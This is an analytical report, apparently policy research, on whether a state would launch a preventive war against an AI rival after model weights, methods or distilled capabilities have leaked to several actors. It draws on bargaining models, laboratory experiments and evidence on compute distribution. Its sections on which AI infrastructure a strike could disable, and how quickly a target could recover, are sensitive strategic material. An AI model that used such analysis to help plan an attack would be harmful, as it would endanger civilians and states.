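# Preventive war against one rival when leaked AI capability has spread to many actors

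## What is preventive war, and why does a leak complicate it?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attacker need not have any current quarrel worth a war. It expects the rival to become harder to beat and more demanding, and it prefers to fight while its own chances are still good. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy gives as examples Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and, at least according to American leaders' stated reasons, the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In his account, the main issue is power, and the particular dispute between the two states is secondary.

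A state launches a preemptive attack, as opposed to a preventive one, when it believes that the other side is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. It would rather avoid war but thinks one is imminent, whereas a state that fights preventively chooses war now because it expects a worse one years later. Everyday usage mixes the two. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state builds superintelligent AI, but political scientists would call a war to stop a rival from building it preventive.

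Levy counts limited strikes on a single facility as preventive war, but warns that the state under attack (the target) may respond with force and draw the attacking state (the striker) into a full war. Alliances, arms build-ups and covert action can serve the same end, but he reserves the term for military force. Many states in decline never attack. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

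### The commitment problem

The declining state fears a power shift, which is a change in how well each side would do in a war and therefore in what each can demand in peace. A rival can raise this fear without becoming the stronger side, by suddenly crossing a threshold such as acquiring its first nuclear weapon.

It is not obvious why a power shift should lead to war. Two states that can foresee roughly how a war would end could divide the stakes accordingly and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made this puzzle central to the modern study of war, and one of its answers is the commitment problem.

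Suppose that states A and B share a territory that yields 100 a year. If they fought now, A would have a 70 percent chance of winning all of it and B a 30 percent chance, and the damage would permanently cut the yield to 80. War is then worth an average of 56 a year to A (70 percent of 80) and 24 a year to B. Peace preserves the full 100, so both states do better under any division that gives A more than 56 and B more than 24, such as 60 to 40.

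Now suppose B grows stronger, so that from the second year on it would win a war with a probability of 80 percent. B could then get 64 a year by fighting and will accept no less in peace, which leaves A with at most 36. If A keeps the peace for ten years, it can get at most 100 in the first year, if B hands over everything, and 36 in each of the next nine, for a total of 424. A can expect 560 over the same ten years by fighting at once, so it attacks.

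Yet keeping the 60 to 40 split for ten years would have given A 600 and B 400, while war gives them 560 and 240. B would gladly promise to keep this split. But a year later B would do better by breaking the promise. A knows this in advance, and no court or police force can make B keep its word. A deal that both sides prefer to war may therefore fail because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

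Whether A fights depends on how large and fast the shift in power is. If B's chances had risen only from 30 to 40 percent, A could still have received as much as 68 a year in peace and would have had no reason to fight. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides would save by not fighting.

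As Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that power shifts large and fast enough to cause wars usually come from a government's decision to build something, most often a weapon that takes years to finish, rather than from economic growth. If a stronger state can watch the work, it can threaten to strike before the weapon is ready, so the rival has little reason to begin. On this view, war requires doubt about what the rival is doing, as in Iraq in 2003, where the weapons program that the Bush administration feared did not exist. AI may leave a good deal of room for such doubt, because a copied file is much easier to hide than a large data center.

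### The assumption of a single rising rival

State A's 560 depends on an unstated assumption that A keeps its winnings for ten years, which requires that nobody else grow strong enough in that time to take them away. Powell's model of preventive war has two states, and the winner locks in its gains. Levy also defines preventive war by a shift in power "between two states", and he notes that most of the literature covers only the rising state and the declining one. The usual picture therefore assumes that the rival is the only one rising, so that stopping the rival stops the shift.

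That is a fair simplification for many wars. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, it feared gains in Russian power that no third state would share: the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur.

Levy discusses third parties. In 1914, German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared Russia and France together. Attacking also weakens the attacker, which is more dangerous when there are several great powers than when there are only two. And he doubts that a limited strike is worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. These points all bear on AI, but none quite describes a world in which other actors already have the capability that makes the rival strong.

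In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could tempt states into preventive war. They think such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A leak affects that comparison because a state whose capability has already spread may have no monopoly left to preserve.

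### Four kinds of leak

A leak, in the broad sense used here, gives outsiders all or part of a developer's AI capability. A holder is a state, firm or group that has the leaked material and might turn it into power. What a holder has depends on how the capability leaked.

The most direct way for AI capability to leak is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) says these numbers encode the model's core capabilities. The developer of a closed model keeps the file of weights on servers it controls and lets customers see only the model's answers. A thief who copies the file can run the model at once on suitable hardware, and can adapt it to new purposes, without having paid for the research behind it.

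Some developers publish their models' weights themselves. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them. This is a release rather than a leak, but a state considering a strike faces the same difficulty: it cannot know how many copies exist or where they are. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

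Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, so the original's weights never leave the developer's servers. The copier opens accounts with the developer of the stronger model, asks a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. The accusation covered 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. MeriTalk reported that the agencies traced the practice back to at least late 2024 and named variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models affected. The Chinese Embassy in Washington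 had denied earlier accusations of this kind and said that Beijing attaches great importance to intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

Methods, the know-how for building models, can also leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes among them new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and techniques that make it cheaper to run. Researchers have published some of this knowledge, and employees take some of it out of the company. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

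Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at once. A very valuable method can also be very short. Experts at a 2025 workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, is compact enough that someone could have given it away in an overheard phone call.

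### Having a copy and catching up

Each of these holders has a copy, but a holder catches up only when it has turned the capability into power that ends the leader's advantage. How long that takes varies a great deal.

Stolen weights are most useful at first. They give the holder a working model and can reveal some of the methods used to build it. But the holder still needs compute, the chips and data centers that train and run models, and needs a lot of it to use the model across an army or an economy. The model also becomes outdated. By the figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods have roughly tripled what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together that is a more than tenfold increase every year, and the holder gains none of this unless they can train a successor to the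 copied model.

Unlike leaked weights, leaked methods provide no model to run on the first day, but a good method improves every model the holder trains afterward. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more strategically valuable than any single set of weights. They add that a training recipe is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a holder who lacks these could sell the recipe to someone who has them. DeepSeek shows how much spending may lie behind an apparently cheap model. The company reported $5.6 million in compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

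Distillation seems to give the least durable position, if American officials are right. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Axios reported that he also argued the copies' abilities may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation. Kratsios speaks for a government with an interest in playing down its rivals, but his reasoning is plausible, because a company that learns from another company's answers depends on continuing to receive them.

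### What has happened and what remains hypothetical

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The three agencies' warning concerns distillation, as does the Kratsios memorandum, although the Washington Examiner wrote of foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a March 2026 episode in which the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became public by mistake, but that code was for an application built around the model and did not include the model's weights. A theft may have gone unnoticed, and neither a thief nor an embarrassed victim has much reason to announce one.

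Open-weight models and published methods already exist. Several American companies and agencies have alleged large-scale distillation, which China denies. The rest of the scenario is hypothetical. It assumes that the weights of a leading closed model spread to several states, that AI of this kind shifts military power far enough and fast enough to make war look attractive, and that some government decides to strike a rival because of that shift. The scenario is worth studying in advance because a government that believed it had only months to act would have little time to work out the consequences.

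Such a government would have to ask whether removing one holder would stop the shift in power, or whether another holder would bring it about a little later. It would also have to ask who would take on the burden of removing that holder if every other state that fears the rival would benefit without fighting.

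## When does striking a rival pay if no one else can catch up?

The benchmark case has two states, so the leader has only one rival to stop. If the leader beats that rival, its advantage is safe for good. Whether it should fight depends on how large the coming power shift is, how soon it is likely to happen, how damaging a war would be and how much the rival can offer to avoid one.

### A shift with a known date

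In Fearon's model, the two states contest a stake worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war divides the stake as it likes from then on. Both states value a gain one period away at δ times the same gain today, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient state.

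The rising state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in every later one. From the second period on, it demands as much as the declining state will put up with. In the first period, the most it can do to keep the peace is to demand nothing at all. The declining state goes to war anyway if

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's own cost of fighting. This cost matters surprisingly little. With δ at 0.9, the condition multiplies it by only 0.01. A high cost discourages the declining state from attacking now, but it also lets the rising state demand more later from an opponent that will accept a good deal to avoid fighting. The two effects nearly cancel.

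The declining state in this model fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an attack. Neither state misjudges the other's strength or motives. Fearon doubts that Russia could have reassured Austria-Hungary and Germany in 1914 by promising restraint in the Balkans, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there whatever it had promised.

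Powell derives a more general condition from what the rising state can credibly offer. The rising state can give up everything in the present period and promise part of the future, but it will keep whatever it could secure by fighting once it is stronger. If the most it can credibly offer is worth less than what the declining state can secure by fighting now, no credible offer prevents war.

Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the rising state's chance of winning grows by Δ. A sufficiently patient declining state then fights if Δ(1 − d) exceeds d. In the earlier example of the territory that yields 100 a year, war destroys a fifth of the stake, so Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points. Such a state would therefore fight to prevent State B's rise from 30 to 80 percent, a gain of 50 points, but not a rise from 30 to 40 percent, a gain of only 10.

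### A shift that may come at any time

In both models, everyone knows when the shift will come, but a state whose rival is trying to copy a new technology seldom does. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) replaces the known date with a probability and applies the result to muskets in New Zealand and to nuclear weapons.

In the version that matters most here, state A has the technology and state B does not. The two bargain over a stake worth 1 per period. After each peaceful period, chance decides whether B obtains the technology. A war ends the game, and the winner keeps the whole stake forever. The condition for war uses these quantities:

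- p10 is A's chance of winning a war while it alone has the technology.
- p11 is A's chance of winning once both states have it.
- cA and cB are what a war costs each state in every period from then on, as shares of the stake.
- λ is the catch-up chance, the probability that B obtains the technology before the next period.
- k equals δ/(1 − δ), the weight of all later periods together relative to the present one.

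Because of the commitment problem, B can pay A only until it catches up. Before then it can hand over the whole stake in every period, and it has nothing more to give. A therefore compares war now with the whole stake for an uncertain number of periods followed by a smaller share forever. It attacks if

p10 − cA + kλ(p10 − p11) > 1 + kλ(cA + cB)

For example, let δ be 0.9, so that k is 9. A would win a war 90 percent of the time today and 50 percent after B catches up, and war costs each side 0.05 per period. Fighting now is worth 0.85 per period to A, or 8.5 in total, because a permanent income of 1 is worth 10 at this discount factor. Once B has caught up, A can keep 0.55 per period, because it must leave B the 0.45 that B could expect from a war. That is worth 5.5 in total, so A loses 3 if B catches up before A has fought.

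Suppose A delays the war for one period while B concedes everything. A receives 1 in that period instead of 0.85, a gain of 0.15. But with probability λ, A starts the next period 3 worse off, a loss of 2.7 after discounting. Waiting is better for A as long as 2.7λ is less than 0.15, so A attacks once λ exceeds about 0.056.

This threshold is low, since a rival with a one-in-eighteen chance per period takes eighteen periods on average to catch up and is more likely than not to still be behind after ten. The threshold also assumes that B can hand over the whole stake. If B's government could give up at most 90 percent of it without falling, A would attack at any λ above about 0.019.

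The threshold moves a good deal when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | A attacks once λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| War costs each side 0.1 instead of 0.05 | 0.111 |
| War costs each side 0.2 | never |
| A keeps a 70 percent chance of winning after B catches up | 0.167 |
| Both states are more patient (δ = 0.95) | 0.026 |

In the third row, the two sides' costs add up to 0.4, which is also the size of the power shift. Even if B is certain to catch up tomorrow, A gains from war only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than the combined cost.

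A leak raises λ, the chance that B gets the technology once A has it. Bas and Coe assume that this chance is at least as high as before A had it, because B now knows that the technology works and can try to steal it. A theft can therefore lead A to attack before B has gained any power.

War can also break out before either side has the technology, which is closer to the situation of states racing toward AGI. The state that expects to lose the race may attack early, especially if it thinks the winner would attack to protect its monopoly. Bas and Coe partly explain the Six-Day War of 1967 this way, though historians dispute the evidence. Bas and Coe expect such wars to be rare when nobody can tell what the next technology will do, because most new weapons change the balance of power only modestly.

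The model leaves out B's choice of whether to pursue the technology. Bas and Coe defend this by arguing that B has much to gain from it and that neither state can monitor the other well enough to enforce a ban. Both conditions seem plausible for AI, at least for a copied file, but are less obviously true of a large data center.

### Waiting too long

In practice λ usually rises as the rival makes progress, so a leader has reason to put off the war and its losses until the rival is close. In the example, suppose λ is 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second and so on. A waits five years and attacks in the sixth, when λ passes the threshold. Even if A follows the rule perfectly, there is a 14 percent chance that B has already caught up by then.

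Bas and Coe think that something like this happened to the United States after 1945. It was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. In June 1946 President Truman wrote "drop one on Stalin" in a note to himself, and senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack. But the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

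American intelligence had expected the test much later. In the middle and late 1940s, its consensus estimate was that the Soviet Union would most likely test a weapon by 1953, with a small chance of doing so in 1951 or 1952. Analysts had very little information about the Soviet program, and some wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the market in fissile material. They also did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. A leader that does not know its AI methods have been stolen would similarly underestimate λ.

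The Soviet Union took great care to hide its progress, and the model explains why. If the leader could watch every step, it would know when its rival was about to succeed. At that moment λ would be 1 and the case for attack would be strongest. A leader that sees nothing can only guess which of many years its rival will succeed in, so its estimate of λ may never be high enough in any one year to justify a war.

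Many historians have a simpler explanation, that a war would have been too difficult and destructive. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and had few atomic bombs. It did not know enough about Soviet nuclear sites to destroy them in a limited strike, and the Soviet army could have retaliated severely in Western Europe. George Quester and Scott Silverstone add a moral reason, that American leaders doubted the public would support an unprovoked attack likely to kill millions of civilians.

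Bas and Coe reply that the lack of preparation needs explaining. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the United States built up its forces in about two years. It could have done so in 1946, and perhaps did not because it thought it had plenty of time. They acknowledge that their model cannot settle the matter, because the evidence fits both accounts. The historian Michael Gordin mainly emphasizes the military's doubt that it could win, but he also mentions that long estimates of the time the Soviets would need to build a bomb discouraged a strike.

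The later build-up shows that the United States could have prepared for war sooner, but not that Truman would have thought a war worth fighting. The test would have come in 1952 or 1953, when he would have had to decide with a Soviet bomb apparently months away. The Soviet program succeeded early, so he never had to make that decision.

### How much delay a war must buy

In the models so far, winning removes the rival forever. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) lets the target recover. A war stops the target from arming for N periods, after which it may try again. A second war fought within those N periods does not extend the delay.

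The striker in effect spreads the cost of the war over the time it has bought. War can pay only if

δ × (the target's gain from arming) > (cost of war) × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ^(N+1))

where the target's gain is the increase in what it could expect from a war in each period. Take δ at 0.9 again and a war that destroys half of one period's stake. If the war stops the target for good, it can pay once arming would gain the target more than about 6 percent of the stake per period. If it delays the target by ten periods, the figure rises only to 8 percent. It is 14 percent for a delay of four periods and 29 percent for a delay of one.

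A long delay is therefore nearly as good as a permanent one for a state that discounts the future at this rate, while a short delay justifies the same war only if the threat is much larger. Bas and Coe make the related point that limited strikes cost less than a full war but may need repeating.

### What people do in the laboratory

Governments have rarely faced this choice in a form that allows a clean comparison. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied it by having 470 volunteers at a university in Nanjing play a game for small sums of money.

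The game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. A rising player offers a share to a declining player, who accepts or fights. If they fight, each player loses 5 tokens, the game ends, and the winner takes the 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player wins a fight 80 percent of the time in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second. Fighting in the first stage therefore earns the declining player 11 tokens on average (80 percent of 20, less 5). The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to offer any in the second, so in theory the declining player always fights.

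The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the game | Does theory predict war? | Share of first-stage offers that led to a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Yes | 56.6% |
| Declining player's early chance of winning cut to 70% | No | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise for the second stage is binding | No | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages before each round | Yes | 28.9% |
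| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | Yes | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | No | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | Yes | 71.8% |

As the theory predicts, people fought less when the power shift was smaller, when the rising player could make a binding promise and when fighting was expensive. The rising players also behaved much as Fearon would expect. In the basic game, they most often offered all 10 tokens in the first stage and almost nothing in the second, if they reached it.

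The absolute rates of war fit the theory much less well. They should be either 0 or 100 percent, but in the basic game more than two in five declining players kept the peace, and about as many fought in the two 5-token versions where peace was the better choice. Binding promises helped only moderately, partly because rising players who could have secured peace by offering 11 tokens offered less in 42 percent of cases. The 0.056 in the earlier example is therefore best read as a point around which war becomes more attractive, since these results don't suggest that governments would switch from peace to war exactly there.

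Talking reduced fighting by almost half, although in theory it should make no difference. That is encouraging for diplomacy, but students risking a few yuan may trust a friendly message more readily than a government would. The high-cost version may be more relevant to nuclear powers. In that version, fighting almost disappeared in the later rounds, once rising players had learned to offer all 10 tokens at the start.

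### Bargaining over power itself

If a rival's future strength is the problem, the rival could offer to give some of it up. Fearon mentions this possibility, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models it. In the model, two states divide both the stake and a set of military resources, and each state's share of the resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. The rising state can hand over enough resources now to keep itself from becoming too strong later. Its promise to keep the deal is then believable because it no longer has the means to break it, and in this model war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

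States have made bargains of this kind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets. Chadefaux reports that the agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack.

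Bas and Coe are more doubtful about concessions when the technology is spreading. If B gives up territory or weapons before it has caught up, it will still catch up, and A will soon ask for more. When the technology matters a great deal, the necessary transfers could threaten B's existence.

A state also cannot prove that it has given up knowledge that is easily copied. It can scrap a battleship in front of foreign inspectors, but if it deletes a file of model weights, they cannot know whether another copy exists, and its engineers will still remember the methods. Chadefaux accepts that knowledge is typically impossible to give up or transfer, but he thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge produces power mostly in combination with material things. He suggests treating power as a product of the two, so a state that cannot surrender its knowledge can compensate by giving up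 more equipment.

For AI, the obvious equipment to give up is compute. Suppose knowledge and equipment count equally. A rival whose stolen methods make its knowledge four times as valuable would then have to cut its compute to a quarter to stay where it was. If better methods keep tripling what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, and the rival keeps up with them, its permitted compute would have to shrink by two-thirds every year, so a one-time agreement like the naval treaty would not be enough.

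Compute brings wealth as well as power, and Chadefaux shows that bargaining can fail again when one asset brings both and one state cares more about the future than the other. For example, he says China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbors. So his argument leaves room for a peaceful bargain after a leak, but the two states would have to bargain over chips and data centers and renegotiate often.

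### A war with no third party

Chadefaux also finds that bargaining over power can break down with more than two players. This question does not arise in the other models, because they contain only two states. Debs and Monteiro let the danger return after N periods, but from the same target.

In the worked example, fighting is worth 8.5 to the leader only because no third state can take away what it wins. If another state already has the technology, winning the war no longer secures the stake forever, so fighting is worth less than 8.5.

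## What can a strike still destroy after weights and methods have leaked?

How much a leak reduces the effect of a strike depends partly on what the strike can take from an actor with the leaked capability and how soon that actor can replace it. Developing and using advanced AI takes eight ingredients: weights, methods, training data, skilled people, chips, data centers, electric power and the factories that make chips. An attack can put some of these out of use for years, but others exist in so many places that it would barely reduce the supply.

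| Ingredient | Can force remove it? | Time to replace | Does help from abroad speed recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if the striker reaches every copy | As long as it takes to copy a file | Yes, almost completely |
| Methods | Hardly | Little, while people who know them survive | Yes |
| Training data | Only where no second copy exists | Short with a copy, perhaps never without one | Yes |
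| Skilled people | In part | Probably years | Somewhat, through hiring |
| Chips | Yes | Depends on who will sell | Yes, if sellers are willing |
| Data centers | Yes | Roughly one to three and a half years | Yes, through renting |
| Power supply | Yes, for a time | Varies widely | Only by moving the work elsewhere |
| Chip factories | Yes | Probably several years | Yes, through imported chips |

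### Weights, methods and data

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models and found much of the use hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees think copied models are much harder to find than the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress once funded a $5 billion program to remove from American networks. The committees could ask companies in their own country for documents and briefings. An attacker would have to find copies in a hostile country, and probably in neutral ones, without that help.

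A leak can even give the target a backup. If an attack destroyed a developer's own copies of a model, the developer could recover it from anyone who had downloaded or stolen it.

Methods survive as long as some of the engineers who know them do, and published research survives regardless. Most training data is easy to copy. Only data with no second copy is lost for good, as happened to some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf in 2026.

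### Skilled people

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian researchers, but a country at war can lose its engineers even if nobody targets them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) lists a brain drain after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine among the causes of Russia's weakness in AI. A Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

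A country needs years to train new specialists, though a rich one can hire some from abroad. An attack that scatters a rival's staff may weaken the rival, but engineers who leave take their knowledge with them, which may create a new holder of the capability elsewhere.

### Data centers and the chips inside them

Data centers are large, immobile and hard to hide. MAIM, a 2025 proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, relies heavily on these traits.

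Data centers are also slow to replace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the typical time from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. For China, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, gives an average of about two years from the start of a building's shell to nearly full operation. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) cites a faster Chinese pace of 100 megawatts in 12 months.

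These are peacetime figures, and war could raise or lower them. A government in an emergency can skip permits and planning disputes, which account for much of the delay in Europe. But war also disrupts ports, frightens off workers and raises insurance costs. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a long Gulf war that added a year to construction, the Emirates fell from first to sixth in their ranking of ten countries as places to build.

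Chips and other computing equipment make up most of a data center's cost, so recovery from a strike depends on whether the target can buy new chips. An American company could order more from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, but a Chinese company faces US export controls and has to rely largely on Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

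The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. China would therefore need much longer than the United States to replace the same number of chips.

The target could recover faster by buying chips abroad. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. The United States would presumably block such sales if it carried out the strike, but any other attacker would need American cooperation to stop them.

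### Power and chip factories

An attack on the power supply stops a data center but leaves its chips intact, so the effect lasts only as long as the outage. The attack also cuts power to homes and hospitals. An existing site would not have to rejoin the queue that accounts for much of the five years or more a new grid connection can take in parts of the United Kingdom. Some developers generate their own power.

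Destroying a chip factory does not reduce the target's computing power at first, because the chips already in its data centers keep working. The damage grows later, when the target cannot expand or replace worn-out equipment. A factory probably takes several years to rebuild, and its specialized machines come from very few suppliers. China cannot freely import the best chips, so losing its own factories could do more lasting harm than losing any one data center. However, the most advanced factories are in Taiwan, and an attack there would cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips to nearly every country that buys them, probably including the attacker.

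### How far the capability has already spread

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the overall gap has widened slightly.

The gap between open-weight models and the leading models may have narrowed in hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3, which Barry placed six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models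 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The House committees are more worried, citing an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. They conclude that the United States can no longer assume a safe lead of six months in this field. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

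The estimated lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Outside testers can measure only the models they have access to, so a developer that withholds its strongest model may have a longer lead than any of these estimates.

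Even ten months is short compared with the roughly two years it takes to rebuild a large data center. A target that lost its data centers could probably download a model as good as today's best before it had rebuilt them. But it would still need somewhere to run the model, and someone would have to keep releasing such models.

The companies that release free models are at present mostly Chinese. A strike that crippled them would also slow the supply of these models to every other holder. An attack on a single state could therefore hold back many, although other developers could replace those companies, and the models already released would remain.

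### The evidence on distillation

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September, describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

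The agencies say the practice greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. If so, a company that lost its data centers could recover faster than its remaining compute would suggest. It could still open new accounts to access a stronger model and learn from it again, instead of repeating all the research behind it.

The dependence also gives the leader a less dangerous option than war. The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. These measures could slow the copiers' next models without risking retaliation by force, though they would not take back what the copiers have already learned.

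### Where the compute is

Compute has spread much less than models have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems and attributes about 75 percent of their total performance to the United States and 15 percent to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5 percent. They estimate that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of all AI computing power, more than any country except the United States appears to have.

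China looks stronger in a count of all data centers, including those used for ordinary business computing. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China will have over 24 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, compared with 56 in the United States. But a gigawatt supports less AI work in China, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI sites with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated the Chinese site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips it probably held. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000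 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) covered a report that Z.ai had finished a far larger site using only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. That is hard to reconcile with Cottier and Bye's search, which found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Perhaps little of the new site is running yet, or the report is exaggerated.

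Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, but by August it had used only about 11 percent of Huawei's 910C chips, the main type there. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 data centers in China, belonging to over 60 operators. An attacker could therefore destroy a conspicuous target and leave most of the country's compute untouched.

Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the total at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A strike on Chinese territory would miss all of this compute, and bombing it would mean attacking the host countries. But the owners could end the contracts, so how much this capacity helps China recover depends on the host governments and cloud companies.

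### Does a holder without compute matter?

On one view, leaked weights matter little to a holder that lacks the compute to use them widely or to train a successor. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, and a state took two years to rebuild a destroyed record-sized data center to its original capacity, the largest data center would by then have about eleven times as much computing power as the rebuilt one.

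The opposing view is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls so fast that more actors can reach it each year. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored 146 with about a fifth of the training compute. Running a model gets easier too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year.

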